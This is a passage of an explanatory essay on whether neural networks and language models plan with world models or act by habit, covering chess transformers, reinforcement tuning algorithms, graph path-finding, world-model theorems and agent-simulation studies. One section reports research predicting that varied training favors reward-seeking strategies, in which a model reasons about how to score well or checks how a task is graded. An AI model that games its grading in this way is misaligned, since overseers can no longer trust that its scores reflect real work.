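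They worked out the mechanism in a simplified two-layer transformer with paths of three nodes. The first layer attends to the goal, and the second finds the node whose connection leads there. The extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, so it can learn its part before the second layer has learned anything useful. Larger transformers had similar attention patterns. This mechanism is a small instance of choosing an action by its outcome within a forward pass. The connections in the prompt serve as the world model, and a different goal leads to a different first step. The networks that guessed had the same architecture and generated text in the same way, so knowing that a model generates text by next-token prediction is not enough to determine whether it can plan.

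### Chess without search

Chess allows a more demanding test of how much planning a network can learn from the results of another system's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from ten million online games. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each move, and the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. The researchers then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates from the position and the move.

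To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about thirty times, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Neither the network nor the program explicitly searches the moves that could follow. In reinforcement learning terms, the network is a Q function and the program chooses the action with the highest value.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memory cannot explain this result, and the network had learned to evaluate positions it had not been trained on.

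| System | Searches when choosing a move | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

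The table, from the results of Ruoss and colleagues, also shows that the network did not learn all of Stockfish's skill. Its rating was about 400 points below that of the Stockfish version used to train it, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score around 9 percent. AlphaZero and Leela, engines that learned by playing against themselves, each gained more than 400 points from search. The transformer's rating against programs on Lichess was 2299, far below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Larger networks and more data helped, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether further scaling would close the gap with Stockfish.

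Some of the faults arise because the network chooses each move from the current position alone. Its input omits the history of the game, so it cannot detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and make the game a draw. It also tends to delay when it is winning, because the training data give every forced win a value of 100 percent, whether it takes three moves or thirty. These values do not favor the shorter win, so the network may switch between plans without finishing any. The researchers added code to avoid immediate repetitions and used Stockfish when all of the top five moves looked like near-certain wins, so the ratings include a little help from outside the network.

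With the number of parameters held constant, performance in these experiments improved with depth up to about 16 layers. This would make sense if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, but the experiments do not establish how the network computes its estimates.

By the test of outcome devaluation, the transformer is habitual even on positions that are new to it. Suppose the rules changed so that the player who is checkmated wins. A programmer could change how Stockfish scores the end of a game, and its search would start to find moves suited to the new aim. The transformer would go on estimating the chance of winning at ordinary chess, because its input includes the position and the move but not the aim. Picking the moves with the lowest values would not solve the problem, since those values assume an opponent who is trying to give checkmate, not to suffer it. The transformer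 fails the test because every training example had the same goal. A network trained on many variants of chess, with the aim stated in the input, would be just as amortized and might pass.

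## What reinforcement tuning stores in the weights

The chess transformer learned from the results of another program's search, whereas a language model in reinforcement tuning learns from scores for its own outputs. Researchers have described the tuned network as a policy, as a Q-function and as an approximate Bayesian posterior. Each description holds under different conditions, and a network that fits all three could still be habitual.

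### Learning from sampled outputs

Yang, Jiang and colleagues set out the usual decision process in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Because the state and the token determine the next state, all the randomness is in the policy. An episode ends when the model generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually zero until then, when a checker or a reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences) scores the whole response.

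The simplest algorithm for this setting, REINFORCE, samples a response and moves the weights θ in the direction

A × Σ ∇ ln π(a|s)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises the log-probability of token a fastest. The advantage A measures how much better the response did than expected. If A is 1, the update is ordinary next-token training on the model's own output. More generally, the update changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to A(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so a negative advantage lowers the logit. Reinforcement tuning therefore makes responses that did better than expected more likely, as in Thorndike's law of effect.

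The two best-known algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), differ mainly in how they estimate A. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward to expect from each partial response, and uses these predictions to estimate an advantage for every token. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

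A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even those in a pointless detour within a correct solution. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

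Both algorithms use each batch of responses for several updates and limit how far those updates can go. With a limit of 20 percent, a token in a successful response stops contributing to the updates once its probability reaches 1.2 times its starting value. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a critic, such as GRPO, have become the default. A critic is typically as large as the language model, while sampling many responses to one prompt takes comparatively few resources.

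PPO and GRPO count as model-free because neither uses a prediction of where an action leads. GRPO uses the rewards that complete responses have received. PPO also uses a critic's stored estimates of future reward, but the critic does not predict which text or event will bring that reward. VinePPO, a variant of PPO, is closer to model-based methods because it evaluates a step by simulating what could follow. It feeds the response up to that step back into the model, samples several continuations and averages their rewards. This simulation happens only in training, and the finished model has just the resulting policy.

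### A policy, a Q-function or a posterior

Every language model is a policy, whatever its training, so calling the tuned network a policy gives little information about what tuning stored.

The argument that the network is a Q-function comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. They start from a common training objective, which maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model π0. The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the base model. The best policy under this objective is

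π*(a|s) = exp[(Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β]

which is the soft Bellman solution of the previous section with β added. A language model turns its internal token scores, or logits, into probabilities in the same way, so the logits can play the part of Q*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, each reward function in the token-level process corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

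This covers every language model, including one that nobody has tuned, and the reward in question may be erratic and unlike anything a person intended. For the logits to encode the reward used in training, the training has to reach the optimum of the penalized objective. Even then, they contain more than future reward:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β ln π0(a|s) + V*(s + a)

As before, s + a is the text with the token added. The middle term means that a token can have a high score because it leads to reward, or simply because the base model already favored it. Comparing the tuned model with the base model removes that term:

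β ln[π*(a|s)/π0(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s + a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side has the form of a prediction error. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains this log-ratio without a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, it raises the summed log-ratio of the one a person preferred relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments that DPO could assign credit to individual tokens. They also improved a DPO model's output by using beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable. This suggests that the token probabilities carry information about later reward, but the network could produce them without predicting any outcomes.

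The Bayesian description applies to whole responses. According to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the penalized objective has the optimum

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a complete response and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The base model serves as the prior, and the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence. Maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the tuned model and this posterior. Statisticians call this method variational inference.

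Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only B earns a reward, which is 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying B's probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, gives it a weight of 2.22, while A and C keep weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives tuned probabilities of about 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. A is still 2.5 times as likely as C because neither earns a reward and the base model favored A by that ratio. The log-ratio of tuned to base probability, times β, is 0.46 for B and −0.54 for A and C, and the gap of 1 equals the difference in reward. At this optimum, a tuned probability therefore combines a habit in the older sense, inherited from the frequencies in text, with a stored value.

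In one simple case, training carries out Bayes' rule step by step. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to multiply up to 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1 (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, 2025). In one set-up, a quarter of the pretraining examples showed the steps of the multiplication and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the networks wrote out the steps a quarter of the time. They were right when they did so, and no better than chance when they answered directly.

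If the next stage trains the network only on its own correct samples, and worked solutions are twice as likely to be correct, each round ideally doubles their odds, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3. After two rounds they are the more common response. In the experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues picked the most probable token at each step, and accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent after reinforcement tuning on a handful of sequences. Here tuning mainly changed how often the network used a procedure it had already learned, though this doesn't settle whether tuning can also add new reasoning ability.

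Actual training often fails to meet the conditions for the Bayesian formula. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the probabilities in the example would become 0, 1 and 0. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would occur even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. Yang and colleagues give the GRPO objective without a KL penalty. Training without the penalty may stop before the distribution collapses, but it won't necessarily stop at the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model.

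Even an exact posterior over responses would not amount to accurate beliefs about the world. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with games in which one familiar action, using a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favors switching to a hammer. Rewarding successful outcomes moved the models toward whichever choice was better and closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. It also moved the models' probabilities away from those of an ideal Bayesian, in the direction of the reward. An agent that believes the hammer is 70 percent likely to be right should pick it every time, so a good policy's probabilities need not match its beliefs. When the base model rarely tried the hammer, tuning lowered that small probability further, by between a quarter and a half.

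### When the reward is withdrawn

Korbak and colleagues point out that methods applied while a model generates text can also sample from the posterior, without changing any weights. In the example, a program could draw responses from the base model, always keep B, and keep A or C with a probability of exp(−2), or 0.135. It would keep about 39 percent of its draws, so each output would take about 2.5 draws on average. It would output A, B and C with probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07, the same as the tuned model.

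The two systems differ once the reward changes. Suppose B's reward disappears, or moves to C, and the prompt doesn't mention the change:

| Current rewards for A, B, C | Tuned model, before retraining | Base model reranked by current reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.13, 0.65 |

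This is an outcome devaluation test, and the tuned model fails it. It keeps giving B a probability of 0.76 because its weights store the effect of the old reward. The reranking program uses the current reward for each new draw, so it adapts at once. Both systems had the same Bayesian posterior before the change, so that description isn't enough to determine whether a system is habitual.

Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the preference either. If every response now earns zero, each reward equals its group's average, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and don't change the policy. A KL penalty would gradually pull the model back toward the base probabilities, and a reward for A or C would also give GRPO differences in reward to learn from. The Q-learner with two levers, by contrast, would lower its stored value after each unrewarded press.

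If every training prompt stated the measure of success, however, the model might pass a devaluation test that announced the change, like the network that read each day's values from a sign. The reranking program is also only partly model-based. It uses the current worth of each response, but it scores responses that already exist, so there is no outcome to predict. If the reward depended on how a customer reacted to a message, the program would have to predict that reaction before choosing what to send.

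### Whether pretraining supplies the world model

One proposal is that a pretrained network is a dynamics model of language, because it has learned what text tends to follow other text. Reinforcement tuning would then be model-based learning on top of it.

In the token-level process, the pretrained network's estimate of the next token is the policy, π(a|s), rather than the transition. The transition only appends the chosen token, so it gives an agent no information about the world outside the text. If a model writes a command to delete a file, the next state contains the command, but the transition doesn't indicate whether the file will disappear, whether the computer will return an error or whether someone needed the file.

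The proposal is more plausible if the action is a whole message or tool call and the next state includes the response to it. Pretraining text contains error messages, replies to complaints and accounts of what followed people's decisions. A network that has learned from this text may be able to predict a computer's response to a command, which would mean it has a world model in the sense used here. But PPO and GRPO don't use that prediction when they update the policy, so the training algorithm is still model-free.

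As in the sign example, model-free training could still teach the network to choose by predicted outcomes, and the change in the weights may not have to be large. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-1 part of the update, which changes each weight matrix along a single direction, captured most of the gains in reasoning. This result would fit equally well with training that mainly makes existing computations more or less likely to run and with training that connects stored predictions to the choice of action, so the size of the change can't distinguish the two.

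### Finding paths in a stored graph

A small task can show what different kinds of training put into the weights. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to write paths through a graph of 100 nodes. The prompt gives a start and a target but, unlike in Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, doesn't list the connections. The transformer therefore has to store the graph, which stays the same throughout. They first trained the transformers on random paths for about a fifth of the possible pairs of start and target, with ten paths per pair, and kept the remaining pairs for testing.

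They proved that if the network's output depends only on the target and the current node, as it largely did in their experiments, the ideal solution to this supervised training is to reproduce how often each next node followed that combination. If seven of ten examples went to node 4 and three to node 9, the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For a combination absent from the examples, any output fits the training data equally well. The examples may include a connection from node 2 to node 4 and, separately, a path from node 4 to node 30, but nothing in the training objective makes the network combine them into a route from 2 to 30. These co-occurrence shortcuts are very close to the value-free habit rule.

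The next stage used a basic form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. Valid paths earned a reward of 1 and other paths earned 0, with no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues proved that this is the same as supervised training on the valid paths the network has just generated. Policy gradient helps because sampling finds valid paths missing from the original examples. Accuracy on the test pairs improved under policy gradient but fell when the researchers continued supervised training on the original examples.

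The same procedure made the network's answers less varied. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and each has a probability of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one successful visit to the first node raises its score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, so its probability becomes 0.73. The network is then more likely to visit the first node again, and repetition alone can strengthen that choice further because both nodes earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues proved that once the network has ruled out invalid moves, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid ones never shrinks. In their experiments, the network ended up producing a single path for each pair, and accuracy on the test pairs then declined with further training.

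This proof doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which stops updating on a prompt when every response in the group succeeds. But diversity can disappear before then. The equations that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives for training with checkable answers resemble those for competing populations in biology. In these equations, a correct strategy can lose probability to one that is useful on more problems.

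With a KL penalty of strength λ, Wang and colleagues found that each next node either drops out or ends with a probability proportional to

π0 × exp(c/λ)

where c is the chance that choosing the node leads to a valid path. This is the Bayesian formula again, with the chance of success in place of the reward. It preserves alternatives, but it also limits how far training can correct the base model. If λ is 0.5, a node that always succeeds, but which the base model chose once in a thousand times, can rise only to about 0.007 when the other choices always fail.

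Wang and colleagues also trained the logits directly as Q-values, so that the Q-function description would hold by design. When only the final outcome earned a reward, the logits for the other nodes collapsed to the same number for each target, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Training worked much better with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each move along a connection that didn't exist. The logit for each intermediate node k then converged to

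adjacent(current node, k) + reachable(target from k) − 1

where each of the first two terms is 1 if true and 0 if false. All the useful next nodes therefore share the top value of 1, which preserves diversity. These networks did significantly better on test pairs than those trained by policy gradient. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the penalties disclosed which connections exist, while policy gradient had only the final result.

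Here a model-free algorithm has stored much of a map. In a simplified version of the transformer, Wang and colleagues showed that one weight matrix holds the connections and another holds which targets each node can reach. The target is part of the input, so a new target within the graph changes the network's choices at once. If a connection were closed and deleted from the first matrix, the second would still list targets as reachable even when the only route to them had used that connection. Reachability is a stored summary of many steps, like a model-free value, and updating it would require further training or a new calculation from the connections.

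### When varied training favors general strategies

Each of these networks was trained on a single graph, but large language models train on many kinds of problem. This variety could affect whether tuning produces a separate set of responses for each environment or a strategy that works in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait of a model more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, in which the model reasons about how to score well and acts on the result.

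An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, has a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. In each environment, the model uses a general strategy with probability p and otherwise relies on local skill:

expected reward = p × G + (1 − p) × L

Reinforcement tuning makes a model use a general strategy more often as long as that strategy earns more reward on average than the model's local skill. But training also improves the local skill, and while the model rarely uses the general strategy, almost all the practice goes to the local skill. If the local skill starts earning as much reward before the general strategy becomes common, training stops pushing the model toward the general strategy.

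Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. With ten environments, each local skill gets 1,000 of them, but with a thousand environments each gets only ten. If the general strategy transfers perfectly, every update in which it appears can strengthen it in every environment. In the blog post's simulations, the general strategy wins above a critical number of environments, which is larger when the strategy starts out rarer. *Physics of RL* cautions that the model makes strong assumptions, such as sorting every response into one of two kinds and treating the general and local skills as independent.

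Selection of this kind can also affect traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average level rises when the trait is correlated with success. The researchers tuned a model with GRPO on school math problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features of its internal activity. They froze the layers that produced these features, so the features could change only through the text the model generated. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in the features over 20 updates.

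A strategy's success across environments doesn't show that it involves planning. Commenters on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also transfers widely, though a model could apply it as a well-practised routine. The post also describes a model that memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment and earns high reward without representing reward. Varied training makes such a table harder to learn and favors whatever transfers, which could be a planner that compares outcomes, a reusable skill or a habit of checking how the task will be graded.

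## Holding a world model and acting on it

A network that does well in many environments has probably learned a good deal about the effects of its actions, but it may still choose actions without using that knowledge. The claim that a language model "has a world model" can mean any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Facts about the world are decodable | A probe reads the current state of the world from the network's activations |
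| Transition predictions are recoverable | An observer works out, from the network's choices, how likely each action is to lead to each result |
| The network can state predictions | It answers correctly when someone asks what an action would lead to |
| The network consults predictions | Its choice of action changes when its prediction of the outcome changes |

Of the four claims, only the one that the agent consults its predictions describes model-based control. The other three can all be true of a habitual agent. For example, a driver who heads for their old address out of habit sees which junction they have reached and could tell a passenger where the next turn leads. An observer who knew the destinations of the driver's last thousand trips could draw much of the street map from the turns the driver took, but none of this affects where the driver is going now.

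A system can hold a world model and plan with it even if the model is inaccurate. A driver who plans a route on an out-of-date map is using a world model, and gets lost because the map is wrong.

### What LeCun and Sutton deny

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) that almost no agentic systems, meaning systems that act in the world, can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this is "a very bad way to produce an action". In a New York Times interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), he said that systems built to predict outcomes can plan, and that language models "absolutely cannot do that". He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences before acting is the only way to build a reliable agent. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), takes an observation and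 an action and predicts an internal summary of the next observation instead of its exact pixels or words.

LeCun argues that a good agent should use model-based control. He claims that language models can't predict the consequences of actions and that they don't choose actions based on such predictions. Researchers have tested the first claim much more thoroughly than the second. They have also worked mostly in text environments, whereas LeCun is chiefly concerned with the physical world.

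Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a different objection, about what counts as a prediction. Someone with a model of the world predicts what will happen and can compare that with what does happen. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models have no such ground truth. He said they can predict what a person would say, but have no prediction of how someone will respond to what they say themselves. Patel answered that you can ask a model what it expects the user to say. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but denied that the answer is a prediction "in the substantive sense", since nothing that followed would surprise the model.

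On this account, a prediction is something that an outcome can correct. Pretraining corrects a network's predictions only against words that people wrote, and PPO and GRPO don't train it to predict what the environment will return. After training, an unexpected reply changes only the context. These are good reasons to think that a language model doesn't learn about the world as an animal does. But it could still consult predictions when it acts, because a planner with a fixed map is still model-based.

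In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, also defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that their approximations of it need constant updating.

In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) replies to LeCun that language models are already a restricted kind of world model, in which each transition appends a token. This changes the definition but doesn't answer LeCun's objection, which is about the world outside the text. Dubois's better argument is that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representations. A model reads and writes tokens, but its activations can represent the state of the world that the tokens describe. Dubois still accepts that current language models cannot plan in a closed loop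 with the kind of world model LeCun has in mind.

### Board positions and street maps

Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence for hidden representations of this sort. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used a probe to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. According to Dubois, that work and a 2023 follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe, the simplest kind, recovers the full board with over 99 percent accuracy. Other researchers found representations of the board in chess-playing models, and of places and dates in the language model Llama 2.

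However, a board position is a state, and a world model has to predict the next state. Li's group also edited the encoded position, and the network's predicted moves then fit the edited board, so the network uses the representation. But a habitual player also has to recognize the position before recalling a stored move, so the experiment doesn't show that the network considers where each move would lead.

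In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their outputs included streets that don't exist, and they handled forced detours badly. A detour resembles the swapped levers of the opening section, because the goal stays the same while the route to it changes. The transformers had apparently learned which turns usually follow one another without learning a map they could use to find a new route.

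### Reading transition probabilities from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who sees only a sufficiently competent agent's choices can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment. The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture or training.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay constant, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It takes a goal as input, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less,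 the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often lever L delivers food, and the true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet by either pressing a green button and then getting food from at most r of ten presses of L, or pressing a red button and then getting food from more than r of them. The agent's choice of button shows which result it considers more likely. Red is the better choice when r is 6, with a 0.65 probability of success, but green is better when r is 7, with a probability of 0.62. A switch between 6 and 7 shows that the median number of successes is 7, which puts the lever's probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using more presses makes the goal deeper and narrows this range.

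An imperfect agent can give the same information. If δ is 0.2, the agent still has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button would reduce its chance of success by 46 percent when r is 6 and by 38 percent when r is 7. If δ is 0.4, it could keep pressing red when r is 7, so the observer's estimate becomes less precise.

In general, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

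√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,000. So even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if its guarantee extends to very deep goals. This doesn't hold for rare events. For a probability of 0.001, the bound at a depth of 100 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent's model could give the event zero probability and stay within the bound.

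Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that only ever have to achieve goals in the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. They then tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption, but the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

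*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may see only part of the state, and it may choose at random, in which case the observer checks which button the agent is more likely to press. But δ must now be below one half, because otherwise an agent that tossed a fair coin for every button would qualify and reveal nothing.

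Cifuentes also found simpler goals for the observer to use, each with only two alternatives. For example, the agent can aim either for food on several presses in a row or for no food on the first press. If each press delivers food with a probability of 0.7, three successes in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. From the agent's choices in these two cases, the observer can place the probability between 0.682 and 0.724.

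The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can reach one without noticing. After the first step, such an agent can do no better than act at random, and its only informed choice is which alternative to aim for. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in that case. This question matters for language model agents because they see only what programs and people send back to them.

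Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent meets the guarantee. They proved that any imperfect agent that chooses from the current state and goal will violate it on some goal, once goals can be arbitrarily deep. Like Sutton and Javed, they start from the idea that the world is too big for an agent to know throughout. Their version therefore examines one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If the agent meets the guarantee on those goals, the error for that transition is at most

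1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.7, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 100, this comes to 0.032, about half the original bound.

However, before the method certifies a transition, it has to compare the agent's choices with an external reference, either the true probability or a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues proved that without such a reference, an observer of a poorly performing agent can construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices look competent.

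Lu and colleagues also tested certification in a maze of 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often went in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The agent was a standard route-finding program running on a map built from experience, so they already knew that it used a world model. Their test shows where the map was accurate, but it would not show whether an unfamiliar network uses a map at all.

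### From recoverable to consulted

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In the lever example, an optimal agent's choices fit in a list of eleven entries, with red for r from 0 to 6 and green for r from 7 to 10. A program that looks up its button in this list makes no predictions when it acts, yet an observer would infer the same range of probabilities from its choices. If the lever began to deliver food only 30 percent of the time, a planner could change one number in its model and would then switch to green at r = 3. The list would have four wrong entries, and nothing in it would show which ones.

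Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, which is a strong reason to expect a truly general agent to compute its choices rather than look them up in a list. It is a weaker reason to expect planning, since the computation could combine stored success rates, like the network in the previous section that had learned which targets each node could reach. The proof itself uses only about n goals for each transition, few enough to store in a list. If Lu and colleagues are right that real agents are competent only on limited sets of goals, stored answers remain a possible explanation for that competence wherever those sets are small or familiar.

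An agent can also consult an accurate world model and still miss the guarantee because it plans badly, so failing to meet it does not show that an agent isn't using a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find such an agent's knowledge, although a probe might.

The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging world. In the two-lever example, it covers the case where food becomes worthless but not the case where someone swaps what the levers deliver. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because the agent must know which variables cause which. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still keep pressing the wrong lever after the swap.

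### Asking a model what an action will do

Patel's suggestion that you can ask a model for a prediction is easy to test when a program provides the right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Word to World* (2025) using five text environments, including household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They gave each model the history and the next action, and asked it to predict the environment's response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

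Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65 percent right in ALFWorld with no examples and 77 percent with three. Three examples also raised its score in SciWorld from 57 to 73 percent, but they didn't help in WebShop, where responses are much less predictable and its score slipped from 59 to 57 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, reached 99.9 percent in ALFWorld, 98.6 percent in SciWorld and 79 percent in WebShop after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The ALFWorld and SciWorld scores were achieved partly because the simulator received a full description of the initial state, including things an agent would have to discover.

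Small errors could still accumulate over a long episode, so Li and colleagues let agents act inside the fine-tuned simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. GPT-5 completed 91 percent of ALFWorld tasks when it acted in the real environment, and 87 percent when the researchers replayed its actions from the simulator. Across seven agents, replayed actions succeeded on average 96 percent as often as actions chosen in the real environment in ALFWorld, but only 67 percent as often in WebShop.

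These results refute the claim that language models can't predict the outcomes of actions, at least in text environments. They don't test the claim about choice, because the simulator and the agent were different networks. The fine-tuned scores also measure what a network can learn from recorded transitions, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary agent can already predict when it acts.

### Training agents to predict

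If prediction helps an agent act, training it to predict should make it a better agent. The largest test of this is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, from command lines to phone screens.

Such a simulator can stand in for the real environment while another model learns to act, which makes the training algorithm model-based. The Qwen Team trained a search agent entirely on invented worlds with invented search results, and its score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of the search snippets, so the agent learned to open more pages, and its average rose from 2.5 per task to 4.0. Training with the live engine lowered this number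 to 1.5, because real snippets often contain the answer. The simulator-trained agent might therefore open pages out of habit even when the snippet is enough.

The Qwen Team also trained a single model both to predict and to act, which bears more directly on whether an agent consults its predictions. They rewarded a 35-billion-parameter model for predicting the environment's next response to a given action. The model used no tools during this training, yet it improved on all seven benchmarks of multi-step tool use without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent, and its score on Claw-Eval, which covers a domain absent from the prediction training, rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

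To find out why, the Qwen Team looked in the model's written reasoning for explicit predictions of what would happen next and compared them with what did happen. The share that were correct rose from 69.9 percent before the training to 78.3 percent after it. In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first and changed the list of valid recipients instead.

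*Qwen-AgentWorld* presents these numbers as direct evidence that the gains come from better prediction before acting. The mailing-list case looks like model-based control, because the choice of setting follows from the prediction. But the rise from 69.9 to 78.3 percent is weak evidence that the model generally uses its predictions when acting. It covers only the turns in which the model wrote a prediction, and the two versions probably faced different turns. Nobody altered a prediction to see whether the action changed. The extra training could also have improved prediction and action separately.

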